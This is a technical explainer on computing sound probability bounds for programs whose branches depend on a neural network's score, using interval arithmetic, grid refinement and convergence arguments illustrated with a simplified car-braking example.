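# Bounding the probability near a classifier's decision boundary in programs that branch on its output

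## Programs that branch on a classifier, and why their probability bounds widen

A generative program draws random values and computes an outcome from them. Each run gives one outcome, and all the possible runs together define a probability distribution over outcomes. Probabilistic programming languages let people write such distributions as ordinary code, with loops and conditionals. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) uses the example of a pedestrian lost on a long road, between 0 and 3 km from home. The program draws the starting distance, then draws steps of at most 1 km in either direction until the pedestrian gets home. At each step it tests whether the position has reached zero, which determines whether the walk continues. A test like this, which decides which branch a program takes, is called a guard.

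A neural network can also serve as a guard. The program passes the network an input x, such as a camera image or a loan applicant's record, and takes the branch for the class the network returns. With two classes, the branch depends on the sign of a score g(x), commonly the network's output for one class minus its output for the other. The program takes one branch if g(x) is at least 0 and the other if g(x) is negative. The inputs with g(x) = 0 form the decision boundary.

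Emergency braking is a natural example. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified car that estimates its distance to the vehicle ahead by taking the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a learned camera system. It should brake fully if the estimate falls below a danger threshold that depends on the car's speed. A probabilistic program generates the traffic and weather. The estimate minus the threshold serves as a score, and only the camera system lacks a manufacturer's guarantee. Vin and colleagues handle the uncertain conditions by testing in simulation, which gives a bound that holds with a stated confidence, whereas the methods discussed here aim for bounds that hold with certainty.

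Programs like these also appear in proposals for AI with safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a verifier that checks an AI system against a safety specification relative to a world model, and calls probabilistic programs a promising formalism for such models. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes requiring proofs that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Ammann wants to model systems that combine random environments with neural components.

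A verifier for a generative program computes an interval [L, U] that bounds the probability of some outcome, such as a crash. The verifier is sound if the true probability always lies in the interval, and complete if it can make the interval arbitrarily narrow given enough time. The interval [0, 1] is sound for every program but gives no information, so the difficulty is in computing a narrower interval that is still sound.

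### Interval arithmetic on one small network

The inputs form a continuum, so a verifier cannot run the program on every one of them. Instead, it divides the input space into cells, usually boxes, and analyzes each cell as a whole. For each cell, it needs the mass, which is the probability that an input lands there, and bounds on the score over the cell.

The probability mass of a cell is usually easy to compute. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses boxes because the probability of a box has a closed form under many common distributions. Beutner and colleagues go further and allow only uniform draws between 0 and 1 in their language, since a program can turn a uniform value into a draw from another real-valued distribution by applying the inverse of that distribution's cumulative function. The mass of a cell is then its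 volume. A uniform distribution on a square is therefore less of a special case than it looks, although the transformation becomes part of the function that the verifier has to bound.

For the score, the verifier uses bound propagation, which means that it computes guaranteed lower and upper limits layer by layer through the network. The simplest version is interval arithmetic. It replaces each number in the network by an interval that contains all the values the number can take over the cell. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give the rules:

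- Addition adds the endpoints: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- Multiplication by a constant multiplies both endpoints, and swaps them if the constant is negative.
- ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by 0 and leaves the rest alone, never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to the endpoints: [a, b] becomes [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

Take a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and the score

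g(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 1.

Let the cell be the box with x1 in [0.25, 0.5] and x2 in [0.5, 0.75]. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0.75, 1.25]. ReLU leaves this interval unchanged because both endpoints are positive, and subtracting 1 gives [−0.25, 0.25] for the score. The same steps give [0.25, 0.75] on the box with x1 in [0.5, 0.75] and x2 in [0.75, 1], and [−1, −0.5] on the box where both inputs lie in [0, 0.25].

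Interval arithmetic takes little computation because each operation on a number becomes about two, one per endpoint, as Lemesle and colleagues note. A careful implementation also rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, so that the computer's rounding errors cannot invalidate the guarantee. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), several papers from 2018 applied interval arithmetic to neural network verification, and the method trades precision for efficiency.

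### The three-way test

If the lower score limit for a cell is at least 0, every input in the cell takes the first branch. If the upper limit is below 0, every input takes the other branch. In both cases the cell is decided. Otherwise it is undecided, and a sound verifier has to allow for both branches. Of the three boxes above, the one with limits [−0.25, 0.25] is undecided. The undecided mass is the total probability of all undecided cells.

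*Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives a short program in which a single undecided cell makes the probability bounds uninformative. The input x lies between −5 and 5, and a network computes y from it. If y is at most 1, the program sets z to x + 10; otherwise it sets z to x − 5. The safety requirement is that z must not exceed 1. Suppose the limits on y over the whole input range are [−2, 2]. The score, in the terms used here, is 1 − y, so its limits are [−1, 3] and an analysis has to follow both branches. The first branch puts z between 5 and 15, which is always unsafe, and the second puts it between −10 and 0, which is always safe. Without a finer partition, the analysis can only bound the probability of an unsafe result between 0 and 1.

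The bounds [−2, 2] on the score do not determine how much of the cell's probability mass leads to the unsafe branch. Scores below 1 lead to that branch and make up three quarters of the interval, but 0.75 would be unfounded as a probability, because a network whose outputs range over [−2, 2] may score nearly every input below 1, or almost none. Yang and Chaudhuri use the weights 0.75 and 0.25 only to choose which paths to sample while they train the network.

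### The width of the probability interval

This is enough to derive the width of [L, U]. Let m be the mass of a cell. Let p₊ be the probability of the outcome in the branch for scores of at least 0, and p₋ its probability in the branch for negative scores. Suppose that a share t of the cell's mass has a score of at least 0. The cell then contributes

m · (t · p₊ + (1 − t) · p₋)

to the probability of the outcome. For a decided cell t is 1 or 0, so the verifier can add the exact contribution to both L and U. For an undecided cell it knows only that t lies between 0 and 1. The expression is linear in t and takes its extreme values at the two ends, so the cell adds m times the smaller of p₊ and p₋ to L, and m times the larger to U. Subtract L from U and the decided cells cancel:

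U − L = sum over undecided cells of m · |p₊ − p₋|.

Undecided mass therefore doesn't widen the bounds when both branches lead to the outcome with the same probability. It widens them most when one branch always leads to the outcome and the other never does, in which case U − L equals the undecided mass.

Boetius and colleagues bound the probability that a score is at least 0, for instance the probability that a network classifies an applicant as someone to hire. Their algorithm starts with the bounds [L, U] = [0, 1] and treats the whole input space as one cell. If the score's lower limit on a cell is at least 0, the algorithm adds the cell's probability mass to L. If the upper limit is negative, it subtracts the mass from U. It keeps undecided cells for further splitting, and one of their rules picks those with the largest mass first, because deciding them would narrow the interval the most.

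The formula assumes that the verifier has exact values for p₊ and p₋ and treats the two branches of an undecided cell as alternatives. If a branch contains further random draws, loops or networks, the verifier may have only bounds on these probabilities, and then even decided cells add to the width. Beutner and colleagues describe a simpler rule for undecided cells, which their tool implements. It follows both branches and lets the weight of each range from zero to its full value, so the upper bound adds the two branches together. For a program that gives its runs the weight 50 in one branch and 100 in the other, this rule returns [0, 150], while the right answer is [50, 100]. Taking the minimum and maximum over the branches gives the tighter bounds, but the tool would have to keep many intermediate results in memory. The simpler rule replaces |p₊ − p₋| in the formula with p₊ + p₋. The two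 are equal when one branch makes the outcome certain and the other makes it impossible, and they differ a lot when the branches have similar risks.

### A braking example

Suppose the small network above controls a car's brake, and the input x is uniform on the unit square. The car brakes if g(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 1 is at least 0, and then crashes with probability 0.01. Otherwise it continues and crashes with probability 0.2. On the unit square x1 + x2 is never negative, so ReLU has no effect and the decision boundary is the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1, which cuts the square in half. The true probability of a crash is therefore 0.5 · 0.01 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.105.

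A verifier that does not know this can lay an n-by-n grid over the square. Number the columns i and the rows j from 0 to n − 1. On cell (i, j) interval arithmetic gives the score limits

[(i + j)/n − 1, (i + j + 2)/n − 1].

The lower limit is at least 0 when i + j ≥ n, and the upper limit is below 0 when i + j ≤ n − 3. Only the cells on the diagonals i + j = n − 1 and i + j = n − 2 are left undecided. These diagonals have n and n − 1 cells, respectively, and each cell has mass 1/n², so the undecided mass is (2n − 1)/n².

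At n = 4 the grid has 16 cells. Six are certain to brake, three are certain to continue, and seven are undecided, with a total mass of 0.4375. The decided cells contribute (6 · 0.01 + 3 · 0.2)/16 = 0.04125 to both bounds. The undecided cells add 0.4375 · 0.01 to the lower bound and 0.4375 · 0.2 to the upper bound. The interval is therefore [0.0456, 0.1288], and its width is 0.4375 · 0.19, matching the formula. (Under the simpler rule for following both branches, it would be [0.0413, 0.1331].) At n = 32 the undecided mass falls to 0.0615 and the interval narrows to [0.0963, 0.1080].

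The midpoint of such an interval is not an estimate of the true value. At n = 4 the midpoint is 0.087, well below the true value of 0.105. This is because the boundary splits in half only the n cells of one undecided diagonal. Each of the n − 1 cells of the other diagonal lies entirely on the "continue" side except for one corner, where the score is exactly 0 and the car brakes. A single point has no probability, so counting these cells as "continue" would not change the answer. But a verifier that has only an upper limit of 0 on the score cannot do this in general, because a ReLU network can have a score of exactly 0 over a whole region.

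Making the grid finer everywhere wastes computation, because a decided cell stays decided when the verifier splits it. Refinement usually means splitting only the undecided cells. If the verifier starts with the whole square and splits each undecided cell into four, it reaches the same result as the 32-by-32 grid after computing score limits for 229 cells instead of 1,024. For other boundaries and in more dimensions, how fast the undecided mass falls depends on the geometry. Determining whether it always falls to zero requires a proof.

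### Crossed cells and slack

In the example so far, the score limits are exact, and every undecided cell is crossed, meaning that it contains both inputs that brake and inputs that continue. Better bound propagation cannot decide a crossed cell because both limits are already exact, so only splitting the cell helps.

Cells can also be undecided for a worse reason. Write the same score as

g(x) = ReLU(2·x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1) − 1.

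On the unit square this is still x1 + x2 − 1, so the car behaves as before. When both inputs lie in [0.5, 0.75], the car always brakes, and the first form of the network shows this with score limits of [0, 0.5]. In the second form, 2·x1 + x2 lies in [1.5, 2.25] and x1 in [0.5, 0.75]. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest possible x1 from the smallest possible 2·x1 + x2, and the smallest possible x1 from the largest possible 2·x1 + x2. The resulting score limits are [−0.25, 0.75], which include both negative and positive scores, so the box is undecided.

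The lower limit uses x1 = 0.5 in one neuron and x1 = 0.75 in the other, which no single input can do. Lemesle and colleagues show this fault in its simplest form. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], although the answer is always 0. Slack is the amount by which the computed limits exceed the score's true range over a cell. In the rewritten network, it is 1/n at each end of the range, so the computed range is twice as wide as the true one. Two more diagonals of cells become undecided, and the undecided mass rises to (4n − 4)/n².

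| Grid | Undecided mass, first form | Crash bounds, first form | Undecided mass, second form | Crash bounds, second form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 0.4375 | [0.0456, 0.1288] | 0.7500 | [0.0219, 0.1644] |
| 8 by 8 | 0.2344 | [0.0723, 0.1169] | 0.4375 | [0.0545, 0.1377] |
| 16 by 16 | 0.1211 | [0.0879, 0.1109] | 0.2344 | [0.0775, 0.1221] |
| 32 by 32 | 0.0615 | [0.0963, 0.1080] | 0.1211 | [0.0907, 0.1137] |

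At n = 32, the second form leaves 124 cells undecided, with a mass of 0.1211. Of these, 63 are crossed and 61 are undecided through slack alone. The table also shows that, because of the slack, the second form in this example needs a grid twice as fine in each direction to reach the same undecided mass as the first. With selective splitting, the 32-by-32 result takes 421 computations of score limits, against 229 for the first form.

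Real networks are much more like the second form than the first. Each input typically feeds many neurons, and later layers add and subtract their outputs, so the same variable affects the score through many paths. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that interval arithmetic usually produces very loose bounds because it does not track the resulting dependencies among the hidden neurons.

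The other way to reduce the undecided mass is to carry each neuron's value as a linear expression in the inputs and substitute numbers only at the end. In the braking example, the inputs to both ReLUs happen to be nonnegative, so the ReLUs pass them on unchanged. The expressions then combine to x1 + x2 − 1, and the verifier can decide the 61 extra cells at once. But when a ReLU's input can be negative in one part of a cell and positive in another, no single linear expression describes its output. The verifier then has to bound the output approximately, which brings back some slack.

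Splitting also reduces slack, because smaller cells leave less room for impossible combinations, but in some programs it doesn't help at all. Beutner and colleagues give an example that draws a single value s and branches on the sign of s − s. The score is always 0, so the program always takes the same branch. But on every cell of positive width, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound below zero and an upper bound above it, so the undecided mass stays at 1 on every finite grid.

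## What is proved about the bounds

In the braking example, a program with two inputs, one small network and no loops, the grid gave sound bounds that narrowed as the cells shrank. Beutner and colleagues prove soundness for every program in their language, including recursive ones. They also prove that the bounds can come arbitrarily close to the true value, but only under assumptions that a neural guard usually violates. Boetius and colleagues give a convergence proof that suits networks better, but it requires a condition on inputs whose score is exactly zero.

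### Interval traces

A probabilistic program becomes deterministic once its random draws are fixed. A trace is the list of all the draws, each between 0 and 1, that a run uses. It determines the run's return value and weight. The weight is 1 unless the program conditions on evidence.

An interval trace has an interval in place of each number. A program runs on it by performing every operation in interval arithmetic, which gives an interval for the value and another for the weight. The volume of an interval trace is the product of the interval widths, which equals the probability that the draws fall inside the intervals.

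The braking program draws the inputs x1 and x2 and a number c, which is used to determine whether the car crashes. If the car brakes, it crashes when c is at most 0.01, and if it continues, it crashes when c is at most 0.2. The interval trace ⟨[0.5, 0.75], [0.75, 1], [0, 0.01]⟩ covers one cell of the 4-by-4 grid and the values of c from 0 to 0.01. The car brakes and crashes on every trace inside this interval trace, which has volume 0.25 · 0.25 · 0.01 = 0.000625.

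For a set of interval traces and a set U of outcomes, Beutner and colleagues define two sums:

lower sum = sum of volume · (smallest weight), over interval traces whose values all lie in U

upper sum = sum of volume · (largest weight), over interval traces whose values may lie in U

On the 4-by-4 grid, the interval traces that pair the nine decided cells with a crash contribute 0.04125 to the lower sum, which matches the direct calculation.

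The lower sum is sound when the interval traces are compatible, meaning that any two of them have a position at which their intervals overlap in at most an endpoint. This prevents the sum from counting any run twice. The upper sum is sound when the set of interval traces is exhaustive, meaning that, with probability 1, an infinite sequence of draws begins with a trace that lies in one of them. Otherwise the sum could miss some runs.

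Beutner and colleagues illustrate the difference between compatible and exhaustive sets of interval traces. The two interval traces ⟨[0, 0.6]⟩ and ⟨[0.3, 1]⟩ are exhaustive but not compatible, because they overlap between 0.3 and 0.6. Their volumes add up to 1.3, so they can be used for an upper bound but not for a lower one. For a loop that repeats until a draw falls below 1/2, the interval traces made of n copies of [1/2, 1] followed by [0, 1/2], for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, are both compatible and exhaustive. If [0, 1/3] replaces the last interval in each trace, the volumes add up to only 2/3, and the set is no longer exhaustive.

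The proof of soundness relies on interval arithmetic, which guarantees that every trace inside an interval trace has its value and weight inside the computed intervals. For an interval trace in the lower sum, all runs end in U with at least the smallest weight in the computed interval, so the volume times that weight cannot exceed what those runs contribute. Compatibility allows these contributions to be added. The proof for the upper sum uses the reverse argument, with exhaustiveness in place of compatibility. Neither argument depends on how tight the intervals are, so a verifier with very loose score limits is still sound.

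### When the guard's interval straddles zero

The conditional in this language tests whether a number is at most 0, so a program that brakes when g(x) ≥ 0 has to test −g(x). On an interval trace, the number becomes an interval. If the whole interval is at most 0 or above 0, execution takes one branch. If the interval contains both 0 and positive numbers, none of the basic rules applies and execution gets stuck, which happens exactly when the cell is undecided.

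A stuck interval trace receives the least informative result possible, which allows any value and any weight between 0 and infinity. It correctly adds nothing to the lower bound on the crash probability, but it adds infinity to the upper bound. The seven undecided cells of the 4-by-4 grid therefore make the upper bound infinite, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

This can be avoided in theory without new rules, because a set of interval traces may be countably infinite. Ever smaller boxes can fill the triangles on both sides of the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1 without touching it, and the diagonal has no area. But a verifier needs a finite set in practice. Even testing whether a single draw is at most 0 takes infinitely many boxes, since [1/2, 1], [1/4, 1/2], [1/8, 1/4] and so on get closer to 0 but never reach it.

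To get finite upper bounds from finitely many boxes, Beutner and colleagues add the simpler rule for undecided cells, which follows both branches and sets the lower end of each weight's range to zero. This rule can never improve a lower bound, so an undecided cell adds nothing to the lower bound even if the car risks a crash in both branches.

### The completeness theorem and its assumptions

Suppose a program terminates with probability 1 and meets the two assumptions below. Beutner and colleagues prove that, for any interval of outcomes and any ε > 0, there is a countable, compatible and exhaustive set of interval traces whose lower and upper sums both lie within ε of the true value. They treat each path through the program separately. The draws that lead along a path form a region, and boxes fill that region except for a set of volume zero. The sums over finer and finer boxes are the Riemann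 sums that define an integral.

Finitely many interval traces are always enough for the lower bound. They are also enough for the upper bound in programs without conditioning, where one can count everything outside them as a possible crash. This raises the bound by at most the probability outside those traces.

One assumption is that each random draw occurs at most once in each guard, in each weight and in the returned value. This excludes the program that branches on s − s. Beutner and colleagues report that most examples they encountered in the literature satisfy the assumption.

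Neural guards generally do not satisfy the assumption that each input is used at most once. The first form of the braking network, ReLU(x1 + x2) − 1, does satisfy it. The equivalent form ReLU(2·x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1) − 1 uses x1 twice and so violates it, yet its bounds still narrowed as the grid became finer. A typical network also violates the assumption, because it feeds every input to every neuron in its first layer. The assumption is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and it excludes far too many networks.

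A program can meet the condition by treating the whole network as one primitive function, an operation that the language executes in a single step. The guard then has the form g(x1, x2) and mentions each draw once. The other assumption concerns the primitive functions, which now include the network. Each function must be continuous on each of countably many boxes that together cover its domain. For any interval of outputs, it must also be possible to fill the set of inputs that produce them with boxes, except for a set of volume zero. Any composition of primitive functions must itself be a primitive function.

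Beutner and colleagues construct a family of functions that satisfy this assumption. Roughly, each function must have a nonzero slope in every input that affects it, which excludes ReLU because it is flat on half the number line. But ReLU networks also satisfy the assumption. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many polytopes (regions with flat sides) and is linear on each. The inputs with scores in a given interval therefore form a finite union of polytopes, and boxes can fill each polytope except for its surface. Compositions of piecewise linear functions are also piecewise linear.

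The theorem covers ReLU guards if the whole network is treated as a single primitive function, but its definition of interval arithmetic then requires the exact range of that function over a box. This range is trivial to compute for an addition. For a network, deciding whether the exact lower limit is at least 0 means determining whether every input in the box has a nonnegative score, which is the standard problem of neural network verification. Boetius and colleagues describe how verifiers solve it completely by repeatedly splitting the box. If a tool uses looser limits that are faster to compute, its bounds remain sound, but the theorem no longer shows that they converge.

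### Convergence with loose score limits

Boetius and colleagues require the score limits to be convergent, meaning that the distance between the computed upper and lower limits goes to zero as a cell shrinks to a point. The limits do not have to give the exact range. Interval arithmetic converges on the networks they consider. For ReLU networks, the computed range is at most K times the cell's width, where K is a constant for the network. They show that CROWN, a widely used method that bounds a network by linear expressions, also converges, because its limits always lie inside those of a looser method that converges.

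Their other main condition is that the score equals zero with probability zero. Under these conditions the undecided mass tends to zero, which Boetius and colleagues prove by contradiction for an algorithm that splits a few cells at a time. If all undecided cells shrink together, a direct proof takes a few lines.

Suppose the input space is bounded and a given cell is undecided. Let V be the variation of the score over the cell, which is its true maximum minus its true minimum. Let S be the slack, so that the computed lower limit is at least the true minimum minus S, and the computed upper limit is at most the true maximum plus S.

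- The computed lower limit is negative, so the true minimum is below S. No input in the cell can then score more than S + V.
- The computed upper limit is at least 0, so the true maximum is at least −S. No input in the cell can then score less than −(S + V).

Every input x in an undecided cell therefore satisfies |g(x)| ≤ S + V. Let h be the largest value of S + V among the undecided cells. Then

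undecided mass ≤ P(|g(x)| ≤ h).

As the cells shrink, V goes to zero because the score is continuous, and S goes to zero because the limits are convergent. So h goes to zero, and the sets where |g(x)| ≤ h shrink to the set where g(x) = 0. The right-hand side therefore tends to P(g(x) = 0), which is zero by assumption. If the inputs are unbounded, the same argument works inside a box that contains all but a tiny share of the probability.

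The braking example shows how tight this inequality is. On an n-by-n grid, the score varies by 2/n over a cell, and the first form of the network has no slack, so h = 2/n. The strip where |x1 + x2 − 1| ≤ 2/n has area 1 − (1 − 2/n)². At n = 32 the area is 0.121, about twice the actual undecided mass of 0.0615. The second form has slack 1/n, so h = 3/n. At the same n, the inequality gives 0.179, compared with an actual undecided mass of 0.121.

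The proof does not show how long convergence takes. The constant K can be as large as the product of each layer's largest sum of absolute weights feeding one neuron. With six layers and a sum of 10 in each, the product is a million, so a guarantee based on K alone would need cells about a millionth of a unit wide. Boetius and colleagues note that computing these probabilities exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

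An algorithm that does not shrink all the undecided cells together must also eventually return to every undecided cell that has positive probability and eventually cut every dimension. In the braking example, suppose that a verifier only cuts x1. Every cell is then a strip in which x2 runs from 0 to 1. However thin the strip, the score is negative near one end and positive near the other, so the undecided mass stays at 1. Choosing the cells with the most mass and cutting the longest edge meets both conditions. In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues instead cut the dimension that they estimate will improve the score limits most. Their theorem does not cover this choice, but it does cover a variant that cuts the longest edge at regular intervals, which they found performs comparably.

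Even bounds that converge may not settle a yes-or-no question. In the braking example, the true crash probability is 0.105, but no grid can settle whether it is at most 0.105, because the upper bound always stays slightly above that number. Boetius and colleagues exclude this case with a further assumption. A developer can avoid it by asking whether the probability is at most 0.106.

### Ties

A score of exactly zero is a tie between the two classes. For most smooth score functions ties have probability zero, but not for every ReLU network. Take a single input x, uniform between 0 and 1, and the score

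g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5.

For x below 0.5, the score is x − 0.5, which is negative. For x of at least 0.5, the two ReLU terms increase at the same rate, so the score stays at exactly 0. The car brakes when the score is at least 0, so it brakes for half of all inputs, and all of these inputs are ties. With the same crash risks as before, the crash probability is again 0.105.

For a cell of width w in the flat half, interval arithmetic bounds the two ReLU terms separately and returns the score limits [−w, w]. The limits correctly converge to 0 as w shrinks, but the lower one is negative at every width, so splitting never decides the cell. If the verifier divides the line into n equal cells, with n even, the undecided mass is 1/2 + 1/n. As n grows, this mass tends to 1/2, the probability of a tie, and the crash bounds tend to [0.105, 0.2].

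Both slack and ties are necessary for this failure. With exact ranges, the verifier would compute [0, 0] for each cell in the flat half and immediately prove that the car brakes. In a ReLU network with exact ranges, every undecided cell touches the edge of the region where the score is negative. That edge has no volume, so ties don't stop the bounds from converging. The program that branches on s − s has slack because it uses s twice. The second form of the braking network also has slack, but its bounds converge. The bounds for s − s never improve because every input is a tie.

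Almost any small shift of the threshold gives ties, inputs whose score equals the threshold exactly, probability zero. This is because sets of inputs with different scores do not overlap, and at most countably many such sets can have positive probability. Boetius and colleagues suggest replacing the condition g(x) ≥ 0 with g(x) ≥ ε for a small positive ε. This suits their setting, where a nonnegative score usually means that the network behaves as it should, so using the stricter condition can only underestimate how often that happens.

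In a guard, the direction of the shift matters more. If the car in the example brakes only at scores of at least 0.01, it never brakes and the crash probability becomes 0.2, because the score never exceeds 0. If it brakes at scores of at least −0.01, it brakes for x ≥ 0.49 and crashes with probability 0.1031, close to the original 0.105. Interval arithmetic then decides every cell in the flat half once the cells are no wider than 0.01. As the shift goes to zero, lowering the threshold gives the probability for the original branch, which includes ties, while raising it gives the probability for a branch that excludes them.

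The improved bounds are for the shifted program, so they hold for the real car only if its software also uses the shifted threshold, a small change for a developer to make. Otherwise, the verifier would have to account for all inputs with scores between −0.01 and 0, and bounding their probability has the same problem at zero.

Rounding has a similar effect on a smaller scale. A verifier that rounds its limits outward leaves a tiny slack that splitting cannot remove. Without ties this hardly matters, since very few inputs have scores that close to zero. But on a piece where the score is always zero, even a method that cancels the two ReLU terms in exact arithmetic may return a lower limit just below 0.

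### Conditioning on evidence

Many probabilistic programs compute a probability given some evidence. Suppose an investigator knows that the car crashed and wants the probability that it had failed to brake. If A = 0.1 is the probability that the car continues and crashes, and B = 0.005 is the probability that it brakes and crashes, the answer is A/(A + B) = 0.1/0.105, or about 0.952.

A verifier has only intervals for these quantities. On the 4-by-4 grid, A lies in [0.0375, 0.125], and the total crash probability A + B lies in [0.0456, 0.1288]. Ordinary interval division of A by A + B divides the smallest numerator by the largest denominator and the largest numerator by the smallest denominator, which gives [0.29, 2.74]. The upper bound is useless because the ratio can't exceed 1.

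This happens because interval division treats A and A + B as unrelated, although A occurs in both. Interval subtraction has the same problem with x − x. The ratio A/(A + B) increases with A and decreases with B, so the lower bound should combine the smallest A with the largest B, and the upper bound the largest A with the smallest B. Here B lies in [0.00375, 0.008125], which gives the bounds [0.82, 0.97] from the same grid and score limits.

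| Grid | Ordinary interval division | Separate bounds on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | [0.291, 2.740] | [0.822, 0.971] |
| 32 by 32 | [0.841, 1.071] | [0.943, 0.955] |

Fairness questions also lead to ratios. Boetius and colleagues verify whether a network hires people from a disadvantaged group at, say, 80% or more of the rate for an advantaged group. Each rate is a conditional probability, which is a ratio of two probabilities, so their algorithm bounds four probabilities and combines the intervals by interval arithmetic. If the four intervals converge and the groups have positive probability, the combined interval also converges. But as long as the lower bound on a denominator is zero, the upper bound on the ratio is infinite.

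Rare evidence makes conditioning expensive. Suppose that the verifier has established a probability of at least z for the evidence, and that a further mass m is undecided and could go either to A or to B, or could turn out not to match the evidence at all. The lower bound on the conditional probability assigns all of m to B, and the upper bound assigns all of it to A. The width of the interval is then

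m/(z + m).

An undecided mass of 0.005 keeps the width below 0.01 when z is 0.5, but when z is 0.0001, the mass must be about one in a million.

A program can also weight its runs by how well they fit the evidence. In the example of the lost pedestrian, a step counter reports 1.1 km, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1 km. The program weights each run by the density of that reading given the distance walked in that run. In the programming language of Beutner and colleagues, the conditional probability of an outcome is the total weight of the runs with that outcome divided by the total weight of all runs. Weights vary within a cell, so even a cell with a decided guard adds its volume times the difference between its largest and smallest weight to the gap between the bounds on total weight. Splitting the cell reduces this contribution.

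Unbounded weights cause a worse problem. Beutner and colleagues construct a loop that doubles the weight of a run in every round, while the chance of another round falls fast enough to keep the total weight finite. Any finite exhaustive set of interval traces must include one that covers infinitely many different numbers of rounds, so the weights on it have no upper limit. The upper bound from any such set is therefore infinite, even if the verifier computes the exact range of the weights. An infinite upper bound on the total weight also makes the lower bound on a conditional probability zero.

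### Paths that the verifier has not explored

Undecided mass can come from loops as well as from guards with inconclusive score limits. A program with a loop can have infinitely many paths, but a verifier can explore only finitely many, and the unexplored paths could lead to any outcome.

Filieri, Păsăreanu and Visser (2013), in *Reliability Analysis in Symbolic Pathfinder*, measured this in a simplified controller for an aircraft flap. The flap has 16 positions, and an actuator moves it toward a goal while wind pushes it off course. The analysis follows each path up to a depth limit and labels it a success, a failure or "grey", which means that the limit cut it off. Because all inputs are whole numbers and the guards are linear, the tool can count exactly how many inputs follow each path. No guard is ever inconclusive, so all the undecided mass comes from grey paths. In weak wind, with the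 stronger of two actuators, their figures give the following bounds on the probability of success, if one counts every grey path first as a failure and then as a success:

| Depth limit | Probability of grey paths | Bounds on success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1242 | [0.5968, 0.7210] |
| 30 | 0.0226 | [0.6536, 0.6762] |
| 50 | 0.0156 | [0.6573, 0.6729] |
| 70 | 0.0108 | [0.6595, 0.6703] |

The first increase in depth removes most of the grey probability, and later increases remove much less. Filieri and colleagues explain that this probability cannot reach zero in this program because some wind values keep the actuator from ever reaching its goal. This is why Beutner and colleagues assume in their completeness theorem that programs terminate with probability 1.

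In *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs*, Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani (2013) also explore a limited set of paths. They choose finitely many, compute an interval for the probability of the outcome along each, and add the intervals. If the chosen paths have a total probability of at least 1 − c, a "coverage" bound, the remaining paths can add at most c to the upper bound and nothing to the lower one.

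This works because each run has weight 1. Beutner and colleagues point out that with graded evidence, a set of paths with tiny probability can have an enormous total weight, so c no longer limits what the unexplored paths contribute. Their tool therefore also analyzes those paths, but coarsely. It replaces the rest of a loop with intervals for the value it can return and the weight it can add. For example, when it cuts off the pedestrian's walk, it lets the remaining distance be anything from zero to infinity. The weight is still bounded, because the density of the step counter's reading is never more than about 4.

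In a program with a neural guard, the two sources of undecided mass interact. Suppose the car takes a fresh, independent sensor reading at every step until it brakes. Half of all readings make it brake, so the probability that it is still driving after ten readings is 0.5 to the power of 10, or about 0.001. A verifier with the 4-by-4 grid can rule out continuing on only 6 of the 16 cells, so its bound on the same probability is 0.625 to the power of 10, or about 0.009. With the 32-by-32 grid, the bound falls to 0.0013. Inconclusive score limits therefore make the verifier overestimate the probability of the unexplored part of the program, and refining the cells lowers the bound even if the verifier explores no further.

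## What geometry says about how fast the undecided mass shrinks

For most networks the undecided mass goes to zero as the cells shrink, but the convergence proof gives no useful estimate of how many cells a verifier needs. That number depends on the geometry of the decision boundary and, above all, on the number of inputs.

### The mass and number of undecided cells

Suppose that the inputs are uniform on the unit cube in d dimensions and that a verifier with exact score limits divides it into smaller cubes of side h. A flat piece of boundary perpendicular to one axis crosses a single layer of cells. The layer has thickness h, so if the piece has area A, the undecided mass is about A · h. A tilted piece crosses more cells, because a cube is longer along its diagonals. This multiplies the mass by a factor c between 1 and √d, the sum of the absolute coordinates of the unit vector perpendicular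 to the piece:

undecided mass ≈ c · A · h

If the inputs are not uniformly distributed, A is the area of the boundary weighted by the probability density of inputs at each point. The approximation is good once the cells are small compared with the bends in the boundary.

In the braking example, the boundary is a diagonal of length √2, and c is also √2. The formula gives 2h, or 2/n on an n-by-n grid, and the exact value is (2n − 1)/n².

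Each cell has volume h^d. Dividing the mass by this volume gives, for uniform inputs,

number of undecided cells ≈ c · A / h^(d−1)

Halving h therefore halves the undecided mass but multiplies the number of undecided cells by 2^(d−1), which is 2 for two inputs and 16 for five.

Suppose the car has five inputs instead of two, uniform between 0 and 1, and brakes if ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5) − 2.5 is at least 0. The sum is never negative, so interval arithmetic is again exact, and the boundary again cuts the cube in half. Counting the cells gives:

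| Cells per side | Undecided cells | Undecided mass | Score-limit computations, uniform grid | Score-limit computations, splitting only undecided cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 0.969 | 32 | 33 |
| 4 | 681 | 0.665 | 1,024 | 1,025 |
| 8 | 11,906 | 0.363 | 32,768 | 22,817 |
| 16 | 194,806 | 0.186 | 1,048,576 | 403,809 |
| 32 | 3,134,406 | 0.0934 | 33,554,432 | 6,637,601 |

At 32 cells per side, the five-input car's undecided mass is about 1.5 times the two-input car's, but it is spread over 3.1 million cells instead of 63. Reducing the mass to 0.01 still leaves about 400 undecided cells for the two-input car and about 24 billion for the five-input car.

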